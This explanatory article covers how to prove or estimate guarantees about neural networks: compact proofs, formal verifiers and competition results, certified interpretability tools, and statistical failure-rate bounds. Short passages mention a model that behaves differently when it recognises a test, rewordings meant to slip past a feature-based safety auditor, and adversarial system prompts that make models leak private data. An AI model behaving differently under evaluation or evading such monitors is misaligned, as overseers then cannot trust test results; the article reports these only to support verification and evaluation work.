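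The harshness adds up quickly in the attention table, which is a product of four matrices, or grids of weights or of numbers computed from them. Gross and colleagues split off the largest patterns in each matrix and handled them exactly. This left four remainders that look like random noise, and the program has to bound the effect of their product. In the network they examined most closely, multiplying out the remainders shows that they change the difference between any two attention scores by at most 1.85. Adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7 on this scale. The network later divides these scores by √32, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 given earlier. The remainders are therefore too small to make the network attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one.

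The low-rank proofs were meant to avoid multiplying everything out. Methods that bound the same error with less computation give much larger figures. The last column of the table shows roughly how far apart two numbers must be before the bound guarantees that the larger one gets more attention.

| Way of bounding the error | Bound | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 | 1 |
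| Multiply out some and assume the worst for the rest | 5.67 | 1 |
| Multiply the most that each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 | 7 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the remainders | 2,732 | 391 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so the bound in the last row is useless. All five bounds are sound and describe the same small error. The looser ones allow for the errors in each matrix lining up with those in the next in the most harmful way. In the real network the errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to show why they must. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks, no explanation of why random errors don't build up is shorter than doing the whole calculation.

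The researchers also checked whether the remainders are noise. When they replaced the entries with random values of similar size, the largest effect on a difference between scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders contain some structure. The errors are larger for larger numbers. The researchers guess that training tolerates this because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the second-largest number, so a little noise there does less harm.

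### Does a shorter proof mean better understanding?

Gross and colleagues see their proofs as a way to measure how well people understand a network, as well as a source of guarantees. They reason that someone who knows how a network works can treat many inputs as one case instead of checking them all. They count each proof's "unexplained dimensions", the values its program has to take from the network without any theory explaining them. Running every sequence leaves about 2³⁰ of these, 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves roughly 2¹⁴, the approximately 12,800 entries in its five tables, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³.

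They also found that more accurate theories tend to give better bounds. Many of the proofs that need less computation treat the attention table as a single pattern. This simplification fits some networks better than others, and the better it fit, the higher the accuracy these proofs guaranteed. For the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks.

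Across all 102 programs, those that use more understanding give worse bounds because they also leave out more detail. Gross and colleagues point out that the trend reverses within each class of proof. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups hides or reverses a pattern found within each one. The measure also depends on the mathematician's skill. The mean+diff trick doubled a bound without any change to the network, although it relies on knowing which quantities vary little. The researchers also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

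In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judge four ways of explaining networks by criteria from the philosophy of science and rate compact proofs highly. They value the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity and can test an explanation from any source, though it doesn't produce explanations itself. Jaburi helped write one of the proofs for Gross and colleagues, so this assessment is not independent.

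The best case for using proofs in this way comes from networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations, such as all the ways of reordering five cards, in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that two teams studied this task and reached explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues pointed out the conflict and developed a more detailed explanation. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), it gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Comparing bounds gives researchers a reason to prefer one plausible explanation over another.

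### From hand-written proofs to crosscoders

The convexity argument works because the Max-of-4 networks contain only attention and a direct path. An MLP needs a different argument because its activation function treats positive and negative totals differently. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give one for modular addition, the remainder task from the previous section. They explain the MLP as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin strips.

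In all of this work, people had to study each network and write a new proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to derive proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second, separately trained network that describes what happens inside the first. At each layer, a network holds a list of numbers called activations. The crosscoder takes the activations from many layers at once and turns them into a single list u of feature strengths, most of which are zero. It then tries to reconstruct the activations of every layer l from that one list:

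activations at layer l ≈ Wˡu

where Wˡ is a matrix that the crosscoder learns for layer l. Ideally each feature corresponds to something that a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The researchers worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. Their crosscoder had 1,536 features and reconstructed the activations at 17 points in the model.

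The proof bounds the distance between the model's output and the correct output. This distance is at most the distance from the model's output to the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, plus the distance from the reconstruction to the correct output. A program can compute the second part directly. For the first part, it works through the model layer by layer:

εˡ ≤ Kˡ · εˡ⁻¹ + δˡ

Here εˡ is an upper limit on the reconstruction error at layer l, and Kˡ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify the difference between two inputs. δˡ is the new error at the layer, which is the difference between the layer's output on the previous reconstruction and the crosscoder's next reconstruction.

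This formula has the same compounding problem. If each layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is over 100. The actual error may be tiny, but the formula assumes the largest magnification at every layer.

The researchers looked for ways to shrink the new error. Much of it comes from interactions between features that affect the same MLP unit. Because of the activation function, the combined effect of two such features can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The proof keeps the strongest feature at each unit and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for only about 30% of the total strength at a unit, so the error is large.

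They therefore trained new crosscoders with a penalty on all but the strongest feature. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Raising the share to 92% increased the reconstruction error by about a quarter. When they deleted every feature except the strongest at each unit in the model's second layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its performance, while an ordinary one kept 10%. With a stronger penalty, though, even a crosscoder with all its features had only about half of the ordinary crosscoder's performance in that layer.

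The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The researchers have worked out the interaction error in full only for MLPs. They have a first version for attention and none yet for layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. They expect better bounds to need longer proofs.

Even a non-vacuous bound for the whole model would guarantee less than the Max-of-20 bounds do. It would cover only the model's average performance on its training data, a long but finite list of texts that one could also check by running the model on each. The Max-of-20 proofs cover every sequence because a simple rule defines the right answer for each one, and ordinary text has no such rule.

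Larger models are also difficult because they store many more features than they have units, so the features overlap and interfere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe finding informative bounds for such models as an open problem. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how the unexplained errors typically behave instead of assuming the worst case, for example by treating them as independent noise unless there is evidence of a pattern. This would stop small errors from making the bounds vacuous. However, if the errors reinforced one another, the estimate could exceed the true accuracy, which B never can.

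## How do formal verifiers handle continuous inputs, and how large a network can they check?

The Max-of-4 networks take whole numbers as inputs, but distances, angles and pixel brightness vary continuously. Formal verifiers therefore treat inputs as real numbers and check whole regions, each containing infinitely many points. They are general-purpose tools that take a network and a specification and search for a proof or a counterexample, without anyone having to understand the network first.

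### From a region of inputs to a range of outputs

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the method:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 2

The output is 0 until x reaches 0, rises with x until both equal 1, and then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier calculates bounds layer by layer.

The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. For example, an output of 2 would require ReLU(x) = 2, which means x = 2, and ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which means x is at most 1.

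Verifiers can keep this connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is never above the line 2(x + 1)/3, and ReLU(x − 1) is never below a(x − 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Subtracting gives

f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − a(x − 1)

If a is 2/3, the terms with x cancel and the upper bound is 4/3. The same method gives a lower bound of −1/3. The slope matters because a = 0 or a = 1 gives an upper bound of 2, no better than interval arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, a standard optimisation method.

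If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the region. In this example the natural places to split are 0 and 1, where the two units switch on.

| Values of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) | Range from intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | [0, 1] |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |

Within each piece, the network computes a linear function, so a verifier that tracks the linear expressions gets the exact range, [0, 1]. A verifier that uses only intervals still overestimates the upper bound on the piece between 1 and 2. Cutting that piece into n equal parts reduces the overshoot to 1/n, so proving that f(x) ≤ 1.01 takes 100 parts, and no finite number of parts is enough to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.

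Branch and bound repeats these steps automatically. The verifier computes bounds for a region, discards the region if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it and tries again. It can split the range of an input, as in the table, or split on a unit, treating on and off as separate cases. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs for small problems and units for larger ReLU networks.

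A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it returns either a proof or a counterexample for every problem it accepts. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but not complete. For example, it can't prove the true bound f(x) ≤ 1.5, so it returns "unknown". The competition included a deliberately simple verifier, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

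How hard a function is to verify also depends on how the network computes it. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) gives the same outputs as f, but interval arithmetic finds its true range without any splitting. Developers can therefore train networks to be easy to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theoretical results that extend the idea to much more general functions, but notes that the known construction is likely to need exponentially large networks. The competition also uses a tool called Relusplitter to rewrite networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

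### Why the number of cases can explode

A ReLU unit is stable over a region if it is on for every input in the region or off for every input, and unstable otherwise. With k unstable units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. The example has two unstable units and four combinations, one of which is impossible because x can't be both below 0 and above 1. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A verifier never examines that many, because a small region leaves most units stable and one good bound can settle a huge number of combinations at once, though neither is guaranteed.

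Deciding whether a region contains an input that violates the specification is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the region and the specification. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Here, a proposed solution can list which units are on. The network then becomes a linear expression, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input in the region turns on exactly those units and violates the specification.

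To see why the problem is among the hardest in NP, consider 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete puzzle. It asks whether one can choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, this clause becomes a single ReLU unit:

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

The unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum over all clauses counts the false ones. The network's inputs can also be fractions. ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second sum, of this expression over all inputs, detects them. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

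NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, so verifiers can still succeed on particular networks. The competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers settled all of them, although trying every assignment would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ runs per network.

### From ACAS Xu to a network with 138 million weights

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extended a standard linear programming algorithm to handle ReLU units and split a unit's behavior into separate cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with about 13,000 weights. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

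The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties, 186 problems in all, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved every problem, often in a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and, in the other 47, found a counterexample showing that the network breaks its specification.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track on a machine with one graphics processor. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The overall figure hides large differences between benchmarks, and almost a third of the problems come from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. Without that set, the share is 91%.

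| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Time limit for each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
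| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units stable. The transformers are harder because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and softmax is not piecewise linear. This is so even though they were designed to be easier to verify, with only two or three layers and a simpler operation in place of layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

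The regions are often very small as well. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by one step out of 255, and in another benchmark a camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The organisers and participants also choose the problems and often remove those that a simple method can prove, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen network.

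Verifying larger input regions and more accurate networks still takes a lot of computation. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make verification easier, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about them. It reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per question on 5% of them. The networks trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 classified about 57% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only about 35%.

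Competition results also need some care, because incorrect proofs can be hard to detect. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but it solved only 24.5% of another image benchmark and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. No competitor produced a counterexample to its transformer results. However, the benchmark's designers had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples, so any errors would be hard to expose, as Marabou's were in 2023.

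Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Such proofs would matter more as verifiers become easier to produce. Researchers built one verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no incorrect results in the main track.

### Counting the violations

A standard verifier stops at the first counterexample, so its verdict doesn't show how many inputs fail. Quantitative verification measures how much of the region violates the property. If the example network's output has to stay below 0.9, the property fails whenever x is 0.9 or more, which is about 37% (1.1/3) of the interval from −1 to 2. Branch and bound can calculate this by adding up the sizes of the pieces in which the property always fails.

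*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced NPAQ, a counter for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. NPAQ translates the network and the property into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the inputs being counted. It then estimates the number of solutions without listing them all.

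The estimate relies on random parity conditions, such as "an even number of these 50 inputs are 1". Each condition removes about half the solutions. If 30 solutions remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 30 × 2²⁰, or about 31 million. For a true count r and an estimate r̂, the method guarantees that

Pr[r/(1 + ε) ≤ r̂ ≤ (1 + ε)r] ≥ 1 − δ

where the user chooses the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, for example, a true count of 1,000 gives an estimate between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. The probability comes from the random conditions, not from a sample of inputs.

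NPAQ is useful for rare failures because its relative error doesn't depend on how rare they are. If a network has 100 binary inputs, 31 million violations amount to about one in 4 × 10²² possible inputs, so a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none. However, the solver has to find inputs that satisfy both the formula and the parity conditions, which takes so much computation that the method has been practical only for small networks.

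A count also treats every input as equally likely. For a network that reads black-and-white images, most possible inputs look like random noise, so the share of inputs that violate the property can differ greatly from the failure rate on real images. To estimate that rate, the counter would need a formula that describes realistic images or gives them more weight.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) extended counting to ordinary networks in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. They gave an exact method and proved that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, so they also gave a faster randomised method with a probabilistic bound on the count. Verifiers still have difficulty with binarized networks, even on yes-or-no questions. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems, and no verifier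 proved any of the other nine.

### Certifying parts of a language model

Verifiers can't yet handle a whole large language model, but researchers have begun to certify its parts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked the tools that people use to interpret five models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Gemma 2 2B with 2.6 billion. They did not try to prove that the models give good answers.

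One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which works like the crosscoder in the previous section but describes only one layer. A related tool, the transcoder, approximates the output of an MLP. An auditor might block a request because features related to growing pathogens are active. This works only if the features stay accurate when somebody rewords the request.

Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used 200 of them for testing. In each sentence they picked a word with many meanings and rephrased the text before it. The changes ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rewrite the passage. They ran every version through the model and recorded the activations at the chosen word. For each layer, they defined a box from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each activation.

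The verifier computes an upper bound on how far the tool's output can be from the real activations anywhere in the box. An attack on the same box gives a lower bound on the worst error, so the worst error lies between the two. For single-synonym changes at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median attack found an error of 0.055 and the median certified upper bound was 0.225. For full rewrites, the figures were 0.187 and 1.935. The median check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

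In GPT-2, errors grew in the later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the certified limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. This is partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

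These certificates apply only inside the boxes, which come from recorded runs. An unrecorded rewording could produce activations outside the boxes, where the certificates do not apply. The boxes may also contain combinations of activations that no sentence produces. A failure found for such a combination is a real error of the autoencoder, but a user may not be able to trigger it.

To certify the whole model, the verifier would have to start with a region covering the possible input words and carry it through every layer. Ladner and Althoff report that the regions often become too loose to be useful, and that the model may be too large to check in one query. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example of how this looseness builds up. At each step, a pair of numbers rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by 15%, and an input of size at most ε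 is added to the pair. The true values stay within about 4.7ε of zero. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so the bounds grow by roughly 20% per step and, after 50 steps, allow values of almost 23,000ε.

Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block of the model at a time. If every output from one block's box provably lies inside the next block's box, the certificates together cover the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this, and enlarging them loosens the certified limits. With boxes of equal width in every direction, the median certified limit for the original autoencoder rose from 11 at a radius of 0.01 to 320 at 0.1 and 51,200 at 0.5.

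*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end check of GPT-2. The researchers follow the effect of small changes through the layers with a linear approximation and add an allowance for the approximation's error. In the reported runs, they estimated that error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor of up to 2. The error could be larger than any sample revealed, so these results are not proofs in the strict sense. The paper also gives a fully calculated bound, but it is much looser.

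The first-layer results don't depend on sampling. They cover two attention heads that earlier researchers had described as detecting repeated words. At a very small radius, one head's main target provably stayed the same on all 60 test prompts. This could be proved for the other head on only one prompt, a difference that ordinary inspection would have missed.

However, the radii of 0.001 to 0.002 in the main tests are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A region that small contains infinitely many lists of numbers, but the original prompt is the only real text in it. The proof shows how stable the head's computation is under small numerical changes, but doesn't cover changing even one word of the prompt.

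### Circuits with proofs

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing its outputs with the full network's on a set of examples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace these tests on examples with proofs for image classifiers.

Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and give both the same input. A verifier treats the pair as one larger network and tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount anywhere in a region around each example. A second test lets the values outside the circuit vary over everything the full network could produce in that region. This answers the complaint that a circuit may appear to work only because of the replacement values someone chose.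 They say that even tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling.

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, so the program removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the proof still succeeds. This can stop before reaching the smallest circuit. Suppose one component outputs y, two others each output x, and the network combines all three with "exclusive or", which cancels repeated values, so the result is y. Removing either copy of x alone gives the wrong answer, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one component. The number of proofs needed to reach a circuit from which no single component can be removed may grow with the square of the network's size, and finding the smallest possible circuit can be harder still.

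These guarantees cover only inputs near the chosen examples. The circuit may not explain the same behaviour on other images, where the network might use different components.

### Is a guarantee about a region enough?

The main objection to local robustness is that each proof covers only the inputs near a chosen one. A proof for one image in the vision-transformer benchmark can cover up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, stored images, because each of the 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one step up or down. That is more than testing could ever try, but about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images of that size are possible, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every region anyone has checked. Randomized smoothing, which uses samples to certify a noise-averaged version of a network, can handle larger networks but has the same limitation.

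For many safety properties, though, the region is what the user cares about. The ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft directly ahead applies to every combination of distances, angles and speeds that fits the description, not just to a small neighbourhood around a test case. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, goes further and requires safety conditions to hold across the entire bounded range of states of a control system. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

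Some regional proofs also cover how a system behaves over time. A benchmark based on a small drone uses a function V that measures how far the drone is from its target state. If V provably falls at every step throughout a region, the drone keeps moving towards the target from any starting point there. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of these problems. The benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate the drone's physics, so the result applies to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

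The reply works best when a few measurements describe the situation and engineers can write down the dangerous range of each. It is much weaker for text, because no one can express "all requests for help with a dangerous experiment" as ranges of numbers. The sentence-classifier benchmark instead uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, draws boxes around the lists for rewordings, and verifies a small classifier that takes the lists as input. The boxes can miss some rewordings and include unrelated sentences, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

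Verification can cover inputs of unlimited length, at least for some small models. Xie and Alanwar study state-space models, which process text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. Suppose one number in the summary is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and the model then adds something between −0.1 and 0.1. If the number starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range forever, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. Xie and Alanwar extend this argument to small models with several layers and obtain certificates that hold for any number of repetitions of a slightly altered passage. They can also cover every possible text over a chosen set of tokens, but in their tests those bounds were informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

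## What does a random sample establish about the inputs that were not tried?

Formal verifiers can't yet handle a whole large language model, so most claims about how such models behave come from running them on a sample of inputs. A tester who draws the inputs at random can calculate a plausible upper limit on how often the model would fail on other inputs from the same distribution, even without access to the weights.

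### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution D, runs the network on each and finds no failures. Let p be the true failure rate, the probability that a random input from D makes the network fail. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.001, only about one in 22,000 tests of 10,000 inputs would find no failures, so finding none is strong evidence that p is below 0.001.

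A 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials. In the paper's example, up to 31% of patients lose some hearing after taking a cancer drug, and researchers want to test a treatment that might prevent this. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate among treated patients is below 31%, which they could not conclude from only six patients.

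For more than about 30 trials, the 95% limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures possible in a billion uses |
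|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

*Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, bases some of its certificates on 50 prompts. As the first row shows, 50 trials without a failure would still allow a failure rate of almost 6%. Three million trials are practical for a small network, but not where each trial takes minutes or hours. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier argument that confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours, similar to aviation requirements, takes at least a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. Other methods, covered in the next section, try to estimate failure rates too low to measure with a random sample of any practical size.

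The 95% describes how often the procedure would give a correct limit if it were repeated, not the probability that the limit for one particular network is correct. That probability depends on what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the two approaches give almost the same limit, since the formula only changes to 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

### When the test finds failures

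The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Let X be the number of failures in n random trials, and let k be the number the tester observed. The 95% interval runs from the failure rate at which Pr[X ≥ k] = 0.025 to the rate at which Pr[X ≤ k] = 0.025. For 10,000 trials, one failure gives an interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, and ten failures give 0.00048 to 0.0018. With no failures, the interval is 0 to 0.00037. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three gives because the procedure allows for errors on both sides.

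*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to a single prompt. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. In the paper's example, the sample contained four harmful answers at one setting of the model and none at another. With none, the interval's lower limit was zero, so the test couldn't show whether harmful answers were rare or impossible.

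Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler alternative that also works for scores with partial credit. For scores between 0 and 1, with a sample average of p̂ and a true average of p,

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 10,000 trials within 0.0136 of the true average with 95% confidence. Halving this margin takes four times as many trials. The inequality gives a needlessly wide margin when failures are rare, because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible. If a test of 10,000 inputs finds no failures, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, about 41 times the exact limit.

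Reports on language models that include error bars mostly use a normal approximation:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model passes every question, this interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also tested it on simulated data with 100 questions, and the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, another approximation, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. The extra width is easier to justify for a safety guarantee, because the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, unlike an approximate one, never falls short of its stated confidence when its assumptions hold.

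### The size of the input space doesn't matter

None of these formulas contains the number of possible inputs or the number of weights. Ten thousand trials without a failure give the same 0.03% limit on the failure rate for a Max-of-4 network, which has 16,777,216 possible inputs, and for a language model that reads 1,024 tokens, which has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Each trial is like tossing a coin that comes up "fail" with probability p, however many inputs contribute to p. A larger network takes more computation per run but doesn't need more runs.

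However, the limit applies to the share of inputs that fail, so the same limit allows more failures in a larger input space. If the tester drew the inputs uniformly, a limit of 0.03% allows about 5,000 failing sequences for Max-of-4 and about 3 × 10⁴³ failing prompts for ten-token prompts from GPT-2's vocabulary.

Samples can also show that failures are common, often with few trials. *BEAVER* (2025) combines requests with system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) designed to make the model misbehave. In a test on leaking private information, sampling showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these combinations were risky for each of five models.

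### One bad input among 16,777,216

Suppose a Max-of-4 network gives a wrong answer on exactly one sequence. A tester who runs a million different sequences, chosen at random, covers 6% of the input space and has a 94% chance of missing the error. For a 95% chance of finding it, the tester has to run 95% of all sequences, or about 15.9 million. If the random draws can repeat, that takes about 50 million runs, three times as many as running every sequence once, which would be certain to find the error.

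Larger groups of errors are easier to find, but a sample can still miss them. If the network were wrong on all 2,401 sequences that contain only numbers up to 6, a random sample of 10,000 sequences would miss all of them 24% of the time.

A clean sample could support a universal claim if the tester knew that errors never affect just a few inputs. For instance, if someone proved that any error must affect at least one input in 10,000, about 30,000 clean trials would establish with 95% confidence that there were no errors. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a minimum, and some of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues damaged by altering single weights still passed every random test.

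### What the tester has to assume

The formulas require independent trials, but the questions in a test often come in groups. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction to the standard error (SE), which measures the typical random error in the average score:

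SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic's models on DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

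This correction doesn't help with a clean test, because every product is zero when all the scores are equal. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and rewords each in 100 ways. If all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the 10,000 prompts amount to 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. Asking the same question repeatedly causes the same problem, so Miller advises averaging the answers to each question and computing the error from those averages. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, most published evaluations don't give error bars.

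The system in use must also be the one the tester sampled. For certificates about a judge, a model that checks another model's responses, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires the other model's weights, its system prompt, the method for picking tokens and the distribution of prompts to stay the same. Even a change in temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, can matter. In the example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced four harmful answers in one sample and none in another taken at a different temperature. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently in them, as a later section discusses.

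A person or program has to decide which outputs count as failures. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, thirty reviewers judged whether medical cases involved harm to the patient. On average they recognised an estimated 65% of the harmful cases, but individual reviewers ranged from 6% to 93%. If a grader catches 65% of failures and reports none in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.046%, instead of 0.03%. With the weakest reviewer, it could be as high as 0.53%. These adjustments work only if the grader's miss rate is known and applies to the outputs under test. A larger sample won't reveal a kind of failure that the grader never recognises.

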